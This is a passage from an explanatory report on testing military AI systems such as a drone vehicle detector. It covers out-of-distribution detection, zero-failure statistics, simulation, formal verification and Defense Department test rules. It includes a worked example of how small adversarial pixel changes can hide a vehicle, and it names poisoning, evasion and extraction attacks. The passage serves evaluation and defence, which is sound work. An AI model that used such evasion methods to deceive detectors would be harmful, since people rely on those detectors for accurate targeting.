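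The bound will also rarely give testers a useful error figure for modern systems. Suppose the set of possible models includes two that agree on every clear image and disagree on every snowy one. Then *d* takes its maximum value of 2, half of it is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent. Large neural networks are probably flexible enough to come close to this. The bound does show what has to be true for performance to carry over, and a high value does not mean that the model will fail, since the bound is only an upper limit.

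### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can guarantee performance in new conditions, the next best option is a warning that an input is unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector is software that scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It might enforce the drone detector's limits in conditions that no altimeter or light sensor can measure.

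Most designs use the model's own calculations. A classifier produces a number for each label and converts these into shares that add up to one. The simplest method treats the largest share as the model's confidence and flags inputs on which it is low. Another method uses features, the list of numbers that the model's inner layers compute from an image. Engineers calculate the mean μ and the covariance Σ (a table of how the features vary together) for the training images, then measure how far a new image's features *z* are from the mean, using (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ). A large value means the combination of features is unusual. A third approach trains a separate generative model to estimate how probable the image is.

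Li and colleagues argue that all of these confidence methods measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means that none of the model's labels clearly fits best, which can happen with familiar images, such as one that contains both a car and a truck. The dog that the model mistakes for a truck, however, gets high confidence. They tested 14 image classifiers with the alarm threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, the confidence methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

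Feature distance fails when the model has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could flag dogs as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Feature distance scored 0.537, while random guessing would score 0.5. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave dogs features similar to those of cats.

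*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how generative models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar data than to their training data, even though estimating an image's probability directly should make them better at detecting unfamiliar data. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, detection improved steadily as they made the generative model fit the familiar data less closely.

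One proposed fix is to include unfamiliar examples in training and train the model to assign them low confidence. This helps mainly when later surprises resemble those examples, and Li and colleagues found that it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar objects. Training a drone detector to raise an alarm about light snow can therefore make its detection worse, so a programme has to decide whether it wants the detector to work in light snow or raise an alarm about it.

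There are also mathematical limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied detectors trained only on familiar examples. They proved that, in general, no method is sure to approach the best possible detector as its training data grows if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and in some cases even if they can't. They also found conditions under which a method can do so, for example when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard of learning, which in learning theory generally means that the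 amount of data required can vary from problem to problem. Even then, a tester would not know in advance how much data was enough.

These detectors improve with the models underneath them. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two methods across 59 pairings of model and task. With the strongest models, both methods did well and the choice between them hardly mattered. One reached an AUROC of 94.3 per cent at separating two very similar sets of small photographs, without any labels or retraining. Li and colleagues had been less optimistic about scale. On a harder set of images, they found that even with a very large model, a detector given examples of both kinds still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. The two results are compatible because they come from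 different models and tests.

A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar frames will also raise false alarms, about 180 an hour if the software checks one frame a second. The drone detector's definition allowed ten false marks an hour. Analysts would soon turn the alarm off unless the engineers combined frames or raised the threshold. A higher threshold would let more unfamiliar frames through.

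### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The weather doesn't depend on a detector's weaknesses, but an enemy who knows that the detector performs poorly in snow can wait for snow before moving vehicles. The relevant accuracy is then 40 per cent, however rarely it snows, because the vehicles move only in snow. Reweighting can't help unless the tester can predict which conditions the enemy will choose, and the safest assumption is that the enemy will choose those in which the detector performs worst.

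An adversarial input is an extreme case of this. Training adjusts the model's values to lower its error on a fixed set of images. An attacker instead adjusts an image to raise the error without changing the model, and keeps the adjustment small enough that a person would hardly notice it.

A simple model shows why small changes can have such large effects. Suppose it scores an image by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. It reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. An attacker changes every pixel's brightness by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. Together, these changes lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2, enough to hide a truck that had scored 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02. A tester who used random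 noise would therefore see about a hundredth of the effect an attacker could achieve. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly this way over small changes.

An enemy in the field usually can't edit an image's pixels and has to use paint, netting and decoys. These are cruder and have to work from many angles, but they often work well enough. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one executive's estimate rather than a test result, but his company sells such drones and has little reason to understate how well they work.

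Changes like these can also make an accurate model out of date. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) warns that models trained on static data risk "rapid obsolescence" as adversaries modify equipment and practise deception, particularly when the models have to distinguish between types of tank. The warning is more credible because Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), considers computer vision mature and wants the government to adopt it much faster. Retraining could keep models current, but according to Pierson, classification rules routinely keep the necessary images from developers, and approval processes prevent quick updates.

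### The Air Force test and Project Maven

Two military cases have become standard examples of these problems, and both have been somewhat simplified in the retelling.

The Air Force case dates from December 2021, when Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up a Defense One story, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, had described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Engineers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and it did well. They then gave it data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

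The 90 per cent figure is the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy that the Air Force had measured or believed. This makes the case more worrying, because it is the failure that Li and colleagues describe. If the display had hidden every answer below 80 per cent confidence, most of the wrong ones would probably have stayed on the screen. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the public account doesn't show which change caused the failure. The later Air Force Times article gives the 25 per cent as a score "in real conditions", whereas Defense One described only a test.

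According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. People often cite that last figure as a result for snow, and Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, broadly supports this. She told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognize objects in the Ukrainian snow, or tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, and that detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent. Snow was therefore part of the problem, but so were the wrecked tanks and the unfamiliar setting, and no public figure separates their effects.

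Maven had failed this way before Ukraine. Its early training footage came largely from the Middle East. Manson said that when the team took algorithms that had become good enough in the desert and used them on footage from the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. Distribution shift does not explain all of Maven's errors, because it was also sometimes unreliable in the places it was built for. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia.

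Maven's scores in Ukraine began to rise after the team collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms, according to Manson. She did not say how far they rose, but stressed that the improvement took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war. Since 2023 the team has also gathered a very large set of images of Chinese vessels, and has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said accuracy at sea is "not where anyone would want it to be", and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

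Maven has since become far more important. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven's software platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, and estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users. CSIS gives no figures for the accuracy of Maven's detections. The models have surely changed since 2024, so the old accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well Maven works today, but there seem to be no newer public ones.

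### Do larger models close the gap?

A strong objection is that most of these failures involve narrow models with narrow training data. A large model that has learned from hundreds of millions of varied images has almost certainly seen trucks in snow. Li and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that larger models and broader training reliably improve results on unfamiliar data, because the models learn more and better features. Broad training brings the source closer to the target, in Ben-David and colleagues' terms. Maven failed in the Philippines partly because its training data was mostly desert, and more varied data does fix that problem.

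Recent results suggest that scale narrows the gap but does not close it. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that handle both images and text on about 40,000 yes-or-no items built from everyday and street photographs. The objects were common, but some were peripheral to the scene or had an unusual form. Most models were 20 to 30 per cent less accurate on the hardest items than on ordinary ones, and they failed mainly by missing objects that were present. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised three models' accuracy on the hard items by about 10 per cent.

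The drop on this test might be smaller for a new system. Lin and colleagues chose the hard items by finding cases where two older models matched the object and the picture poorly, so some of the drop comes from how they selected the items. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. The drop is better evidence that a high average can hide weak spots than of how large those weak spots are today.

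More training data does not always help equally on familiar and unfamiliar data. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) studied models that work on tables of records, the kind of data found in logistics and personnel software. With small training sets, performance on familiar and unfamiliar data mostly improved together. With large ones the two could diverge, so a programme that tested only on familiar data might not notice that its model had stopped improving on unfamiliar data.

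A model's type and training matter as well as its size. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, looked for signs of robustness in the weights of 116 models. Such signs would be very useful to a department that can't collect data from a future battlefield. No single statistic worked well across all the models, because a value that indicated robustness in one family of models indicated fragility in another. Within a family, the best statistic ranked 92 per cent of pairs correctly, although they tested it on the same models they had used to choose it.

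They also found an adjustment that narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data by 24 per cent while keeping 87.5 per cent of performance on familiar data. If these figures carried over directly to the drone detector, its accuracy in clear conditions would fall from 95 to about 83 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 55 points to about 42. Its accuracy in snow would then be about 41 per cent, barely above the original 40, and a smaller gap is useful only if it comes from better performance in snow.

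It is also hard to know whether a large model is generalizing. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), data leakage often compromises tests of such models, because the supposedly unfamiliar material was in their training data. This hardly matters to an ordinary user, who is happy with a model already trained on pictures of snow, but it matters more to the military, because the things it most needs to recognize are the least likely to be on the web. As Defense One noted, pictures of pedestrians are much easier to get than pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles. A large model might score well on public photographs of snow and still fail to recognize a whitewashed launcher seen through a military sensor.

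Lin and colleagues point out that the developers of most leading models of this kind do not disclose their training data. As a result, a tester often can't tell which conditions are new to the model, or whether a good score came from generalization or memorization. The safest course is to collect fresh images with the sensor the unit will use, in the conditions it expects to meet, and to withhold them from the developer until the test is over.

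## How much can testing prove inside the defined use?

Suppose a programme tests a drone detector on fresh footage that the developer has never seen, taken with the right sensor and in conditions that match those in which a unit will use the detector. If the detector gets every image right, the strength of that evidence still depends on the number of images. The most serious uses require more images than a programme can obtain.

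### Trials without a failure

A system that fails in a share *p* of trials gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a system that bad to pass by luck only rarely, with some small accepted probability *a*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *a* and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole trial. An *a* of 0.05 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence.

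| Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials, but each tenfold cut in the tolerated failure rate takes about ten times as many. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established, especially for specialised products that are expensive to run even once.

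A single failure raises the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs 473 trials if one fails and 628 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control software trained by trial and error, points out that this number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The drone detector, for example, has to find 90 per cent of vehicles. If its true rate is 95 per cent, a test needs about 240 vehicles to have a nine-in-ten chance of showing that the detector meets the requirement.

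Good systems will also often fail the failure-free test. A system that fails once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Its developers will naturally want to try again, which weakens the evidence. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time passes about one attempt in 20, but if the programme runs the test ten times, with trivial changes between attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 40 per cent. A tester therefore needs to know about the failed attempts too.

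What a test can prove also depends on what it counts as a failure. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a car detector that discards uncertain detections to keep the share of wrong ones below a limit. When a cut-off chosen under one set of conditions still met a 1 per cent limit under another, it discarded at least 71 per cent of the correct detections. A detector can make few false detections by reporting almost nothing, so a test has to count missed vehicles as well.

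### How military tests break the assumptions

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of real use, and that the system doesn't change. Military tests usually fit all three assumptions poorly.

Video makes it easy to overcount independent trials. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames is ten seconds of footage, probably of the same truck on the same road. One of Patel and Jung's two driving datasets had 6,019 test frames, but these came from only 150 recordings, too few to show even a 1 per cent limit. They reached a verdict in 168 of 240 comparisons when they treated every frame as independent, but in only five when they treated each recording as one trial.

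The effective number of independent frames often lies between the number of recordings and the total number of frames. If each recording has *m* frames and the results of any two frames in it have correlation ρ, then *n* frames are equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With about 40 frames per recording and a guessed correlation of 0.5, the 6,019 frames are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

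It is even harder to choose test cases that are a random sample of real use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that most image test sets are not random samples of any population. The people who build them choose categories and then fill each with whatever images they can get, so the usual error margins don't apply. They allow exceptions, such as a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it took in a year, provided that X-rays change little from year to year. Images from a fixed camera at an air base gate might qualify in the same way, but a test set for a drone over the front line of a future war would not, because no one can collect images of that war in advance.

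Test ranges add problems of their own. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) lists small samples, simplified scenarios and controlled settings that fail to reproduce real operations. The companies that build the models and the government bodies that test them may also be unable to share data. If a range's sample is only six trucks and two drivers, even 1,000 passes over them reveal little about how a system would perform on a seventh truck.

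If the developer retrains the model after 2,000 good trials, the count restarts, because an updated model is in effect a new one. The earlier trials are still useful evidence if the change was small, but someone has to argue that it was, because the formula can't show this.

Testers also have to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. A classic estimate from 1953 uses the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 tests reveal 20 such kinds, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. This estimate was not designed for testers who check it after every trial and stop when they like the answer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

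The method works like repeated bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than some rate *u*. Each trial without a new kind of failure earns a little money, and each trial with one loses a larger amount. If the true rate were *u* or higher, the bets would not make money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the rate is lower. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than the classic approach. It still assumes that testers draw inputs independently from the conditions of use, or at least know how their sample differs from those conditions.

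### Covering combinations of conditions

Random trials may leave rare combinations of conditions untested. The drone detector has eight conditions with four levels each, which makes 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations, too many to fly even once each. But there are only 448 pairs of settings, because there are 28 ways to choose two of the eight conditions and 16 pairs of levels for each choice.

Each flight covers 28 of those pairs, so covering all 448 takes at least 16 flights. With four levels per condition, 16 flights can cover every pair only for up to five conditions, so eight conditions take a few more. Mathematicians have a 26-flight design, called a covering array, that works for up to 15 conditions.

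A smaller example shows how this works. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a pattern of five tests that covers every pair of settings for four inputs with two settings each. Applied to four of the detector's conditions, it gives these flights:

| Flight | Terrain | Ground cover | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | bare soil | full daylight | clear |
| 2 | plain | grass or crops | low sun | haze or dust |
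| 3 | rolling hills | bare soil | low sun | haze or dust |
| 4 | rolling hills | grass or crops | full daylight | haze or dust |
| 5 | rolling hills | grass or crops | low sun | clear |

For any two columns, all four pairs of settings appear in the table. Testing all 16 full combinations would take 11 more flights. The saving grows quickly with more conditions. The detector's permitted domain has 256 combinations, but six flights are enough to cover every pair in it.

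The method assumes that most failures involve only a few conditions at once, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. If the detector fails whenever the sun is low over crops, one of these flights will include those conditions. If it fails only with low sun, crops and haze on a plain, flight 2 happens to catch the failure, but the flights would miss one that needs the same conditions in rolling hills. The detector has 65,536 possible combinations of conditions, and covering every set of three conditions within them would take at least 64 flights.

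Engineers already measure test coverage for critical software, usually as the share of the code that their tests have run. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, explain that this doesn't suit neural networks, where the input is what matters. A network typically runs much the same calculations on every picture, so one picture could run almost all of the code. Their example of an accident caused by a combination of conditions is one in which a camera failed to recognize a white truck. A white truck is easy to see against dark trees, so the truck's color alone doesn't explain the failure.

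Lanus, Freeman and colleagues apply the same idea to datasets in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. They list the combinations in one dataset and calculate how many also appear in another. In one comparison, northern data contained 98 per cent of the combinations in southern data, while southern data contained only 88 per cent of those in northern data. This difference was consistent with the direction in which performance dropped when a model moved between regions. A programme can run this check cheaply before any flying. If the training images contain no haze over crops, for example, testers can start with that combination.

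Coverage does not measure how often a model fails within a combination. A detector that misses half the trucks in haze over crops has an even chance of passing a single trial there. Showing a miss rate below 10 per cent in each of the 256 permitted combinations would take 29 failure-free trials per combination, or 7,424 in total. A single training image of a combination may also be too few to affect what the model learns.

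Coverage also excludes any condition that nobody listed. A full covering array for terrain, light and weather could miss a fault that depends on fresh tyre tracks. Even within the listed conditions, failures may occur between the tested points. According to the Defense Department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, standard test designs assume that performance changes smoothly between tested points. Machine-learning models sometimes violate this assumption, with failures scattered throughout the domain instead of gathered at its edges. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases with tests that build on earlier results.

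### What simulation adds

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, including ones that would be dangerous or impossible to fly. It also lets a tester change one thing at a time, such as moving the sun while the truck stays still. The simulator already records every truck's position, which avoids the slow work of labelling real footage. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends generating simulated tests because it is so hard to collect as many labelled cases as statistical testing requires.

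However, a score on simulated images may not hold for real ones. If the simulator draws shadows too sharply, a detector that relies on shadows will score higher than it would on real images. Running 30,000 trials instead of 300 reduces the random error in the score but does not remove this bias.

Testers therefore have to validate the simulator by comparing its results with live ones, including which individual cases the system gets wrong as well as the overall scores. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 trucks on a range and 90 of 100 in a simulated copy of the same scenes. If it misses the same ten trucks in both, the simulator is probably reproducing whatever causes the misses. If it misses only one of the same trucks in both, the matching scores are largely a coincidence, and the simulator is a poor guide to new conditions.

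The comparison also has to cover the whole domain. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, advises testers to use statistical design to decide how much live data they need, and to assess the simulator everywhere they intend to rely on it. A simulator that matches live flights at noon may still be wrong at dusk, and validating simulated snow requires some data from real snow. Simulation can help testers learn much more from a small amount of live data, but it can't replace live data altogether.

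The department's current rules are in the manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). Accreditation is the official decision that a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (2016) notes that US law bars DOT&E from basing an operational assessment exclusively on simulation. Good simulators are expensive to build, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) urges the department to give testers and contractors common, validated tools so that each programme does not have to make its own.

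*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work on Bayesian methods that combine simulated results with those from contractor, developmental and operational tests. In a simple version, a tester might count each simulated trial as a tenth of a live one. Then 1,000 simulated trials and 199 live ones, all without failure, would count as about 299 live trials. The tester would need 100 fewer live trials, provided a tenth is the right weight. The simulated trials should count for nothing if the simulator leaves out whatever makes the detector fail.

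### What mathematical proof adds

Testing checks one input at a time, but a proof can cover infinitely many. For example, in the earlier model that scored an image by adding up 10,000 weighted pixels, brightness changes of up to 0.02 per pixel lower the score by at most 2. An image that scored 3 therefore stays above the threshold of zero, and no attacker limited to changes of that size can hide the vehicle.

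Neural-network verifiers do this for more complicated models. They calculate the range of values each layer can produce from the previous layer's range. These ranges get looser with each layer, and the final one may be too wide to settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again on each, but there can be so many pieces that it runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million adjustable values, though some of the problems involving it changed only a single pixel.

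The problems closest to the drone detector are much more limited. One uses a simplified object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another is to prove that a network still recognizes an indoor object when the camera moves, but the movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone moves further than that between frames, so such a proof covers almost none of a flight.

Making a network easier to verify can also reduce its accuracy. On one set of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues list a network that was right on 83.5 per cent of images and provably stable on 66 per cent for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.7 per cent and provably stable against those changes on 34.6 per cent.

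Verifiers can also be wrong. The winning tool had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, so a proof about a borderline case may not hold on the hardware.

Proof works much better on small networks with few inputs. The competition includes networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Another set of problems, on control tasks with two to six variables, requires safety properties to hold everywhere in a bounded range of states. For such a controller, a proof could do what no test could and cover an entire defined use, at least as the mathematical model of the vehicle describes it.

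AI is reducing the work that proofs require. The second-placed tool was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and gave no incorrect results. AI models can now also help to prove properties of ordinary software, which makes up much of an AI-enabled system. For a large program, such proofs used to take specialists years. For the drone detector, a programme could try to prove that the display always removes the marks when the altimeter reads more than 3,000 metres.

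But no proof of this kind shows that a mark is on a real vehicle. A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer across a region of images, but the proof holds even if that answer is wrong. Proving that the network identifies trucks correctly would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a truck. Nobody can write one, which is why engineers use machine learning. Even such a definition could not distinguish a tank from an inflatable decoy that looks identical. Similarly, the proof about the display assumes that the altimeter is right.

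### Two conclusions about certification

Many engineers conclude that testing alone can't certify high-stakes uses, and the arithmetic supports them. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for key aircraft components. Showing by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, that a component meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation therefore combines tests with redundancy and detailed analysis of why a component should work. This analysis is weakest for a large neural network.

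Goldman and Tsotsos go further, arguing that evaluating models on withheld images has little statistical foundation. They would rather examine how a model reaches its decisions. This seems too strong, since we certainly learn something when a detector fails a fair test on withheld images, and random samples are possible in some settings. Their argument is much more convincing against using a good score to claim a very low failure rate in war.

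The other conclusion is that risk-based testing with human checks is enough for many uses. Kapusta and colleagues' risk-based approach to assurance aims to field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. A programme does not need 29,956 perfect trials if a mistake wastes 20 seconds of an analyst's time.

Human checks can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a detector completes 299 trials without a failure, which shows that its marks are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In a separate test, an analyst catches all of 59 planted wrong marks, which shows that the analyst misses fewer than one in 20. If the detector's and the analyst's mistakes are independent, fewer than one mark in 2,000 is both wrong and accepted. Showing that directly would take 5,990 trials instead of 358, although the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90 per cent.

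The weak point is the assumption that the detector and the analyst make errors independently. A good decoy may fool both, and an analyst who has approved hundreds of correct marks may stop looking carefully. So the planted errors need to include decoys, and the analyst needs to work at a realistic pace. Checking marks also can't reveal vehicles the detector missed, so someone has to search a sample of the unmarked footage by eye.

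## How is a military AI system tested before it is fielded?

Good statistics help testers little if they arrive after the design is settled or never see the developer's data. Department of Defense rules set when testers get involved and what they can see. The most detailed rules for AI are in Manual 5000.101, the department's manual for operational testers, which took effect in December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone detector does, and does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. General procedures are in its parent document, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which took effect on the same day.

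The steps run roughly in this order, although operational testers should take part from the planning stage.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and contract | Programme manager, with a team of testers and AI experts | Choose performance measures and secure access to the developer's data and model |
| Training | Developer | Trains and tunes the model until it reaches the required measures |
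| Developmental testing | The programme's testers, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Look for faults and check specifications |
| Operational testing | The operational test agency | Tries the system with typical users, on data the developer has not seen |
| Oversight | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approves test plans for listed programmes and reports on the results |
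| Fielding decision | Milestone decision authority, the official who approves a programme's next stage | Weighs the test results against the military need |

By law, a major programme can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on those tests but can't stop the programme from proceeding, so troops can receive a system that performed badly in them.

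The Director approves plans only for programmes on an oversight list. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a GAO finding that in February 2026 the list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some traditional steps to field weapons faster. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes. The manual covers AI systems on every acquisition route, so any AI programmes among the other 95 or so must still follow it, but DOT&E does not approve their plans.

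### Access to the developer's data

The test team helps choose the performance measures and has a say in the contract. Testers need the training data, the model's design and trained parameters, and enough detail about the training method to check the contractor's own results. If the contract doesn't guarantee access to these, the contractor may later refuse to provide them or charge extra.

The team also writes a test strategy, whose scope depends on the risks to users, the programme and operations, so a scheduling tool can get lighter testing than a missile seeker. The manual sets no numerical thresholds, so each programme has to argue for the failure rate it considers tolerable.

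### Four kinds of dataset

Developers fit the model to a training dataset, which can contain real images, synthetic ones or both. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance, since a model could score perfectly on it by memorizing the answers. They then use a validation dataset, drawn from the same population, to check how well the model is learning and to adjust hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step. (This has little to do with validation in the sense of checking that a system serves its purpose.)

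Once training is complete, developers and government testers both run the model on a shared test dataset, so that they have the same results to discuss. The testers keep a final dataset, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It can't share any items with the other datasets, and it has to represent real operations, using existing material such as the scenarios that defence planners work from. It also has to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as a corrupted video frame.

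An example shows why testers withhold some test images from the developer. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the drone detector, each with a true detection rate of 85 per cent, and scores them all on the same 200 vehicles in the shared dataset. Luck spreads the scores by a few points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will typically score almost 90 per cent, and there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one reaches the 90 per cent that the detector's definition requires. The developer would naturally submit the best version, which would find only about 85 per cent of vehicles in fresh images. Its first score was too high, even though nobody cheated, because the developer used the same dataset to choose the version and to score it.

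An independent dataset can also become less useful with repeated testing, because the developer learns something about its contents each time testers report a failure. Testers are supposed to enlarge it over time, which helps if the new cases differ from the existing ones. The programme manager and the test organizations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

The ban on common items also allows near-duplicates. Two consecutive video frames of the same truck are different items, so one could go into the training data and the next into the independent dataset without breaking the rule. For a fair result, testers need to keep each recording, and preferably each location, in only one of the datasets. They have some grounds to insist on this, because the manual suggests judging a test partly by how much its data differ from the training data. Synthetic images need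 the same care, because if one simulator produced both datasets, a model could do well on the test by learning the simulator's quirks.

The independent dataset must include both familiar and out-of-distribution examples to demonstrate the system's robustness to changing conditions. Without the out-of-distribution examples, a detector that had never been exposed to snow could pass. The department dropped the word "robustness" from the Defense Innovation Board's draft principle, but the test rules use it.

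Testers should score unfamiliar examples according to whether they fall within the defined use. Suppose the drone detector's training images included no trucks painted with mud. Mud is one of its permitted conditions, so missing a muddy truck counts against it. In fog, which is outside those conditions, the detector passes if it removes its marks and warns the analyst.

### From the model to the people using it

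Testing the model alone is the cheapest stage, because testers can run thousands of images without a drone or an analyst. They can check whether the model meets its accuracy targets, how it responds to deliberate attacks, and whether it is unstable. Training twice on the same data may produce two different models, partly because training usually starts from random values, so a retrained model needs new tests even if the data and training procedure are unchanged.

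Testing the model alone is optional. The manual lists what those tests "may include", but it lists what tests of the model inside the complete system "must include". It is probably right to prioritize tests of the complete system, but testing the model alone first can catch basic failures, such as an inability to recognize trucks in still photographs, before the system goes to an expensive test range.

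Putting a model into a real system can change it. Engineers often compress a model to fit the small computer on a drone, for example by storing its values with fewer digits, and testers have to consider the effects. The manual recommends several test methods, and one of them, differential testing, works well here. Testers run the same footage through the original and compressed versions and look at the frames where the two disagree. Nobody has to label the footage first, but testers will miss any mistake that both versions make.

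The other parts of the system lose information too. Suppose the drone detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles in a laboratory, the radio link loses 5 per cent of the footage, and the analyst notices 90 per cent of the detector's marks. If these losses are independent, the analyst learns of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81 per cent, of the vehicles. The developer's figure is correct for the detector alone, but a commander who relied on it would expect the system to miss one vehicle in 20 when it would miss almost one in five.

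Operational testers have to evaluate the software and its users together. They measure response time, workload and how easy the display is to use, and check whether the instructions are good enough. They also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognize and react to unexpected behaviour in time. Testers could check prediction by showing analysts a new scene and asking, before the detector marks it, whether they expect the detector to work. If analysts expect it to work at dusk and it doesn't, they need better training or a better warning, even if the detector's average score is excellent.

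The department also tests whether systems can withstand attack. In ordinary live fire testing, it might fire weapons at a vehicle to see whether the vehicle and its crew would survive. For AI systems, these tests must also include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to build or check the model, and evasion, in which the attacker deceives the finished system. Two other techniques, interrogation and extraction, involve questioning a system or drawing information out of it. An enemy who captured a drone could use them to plan better camouflage.

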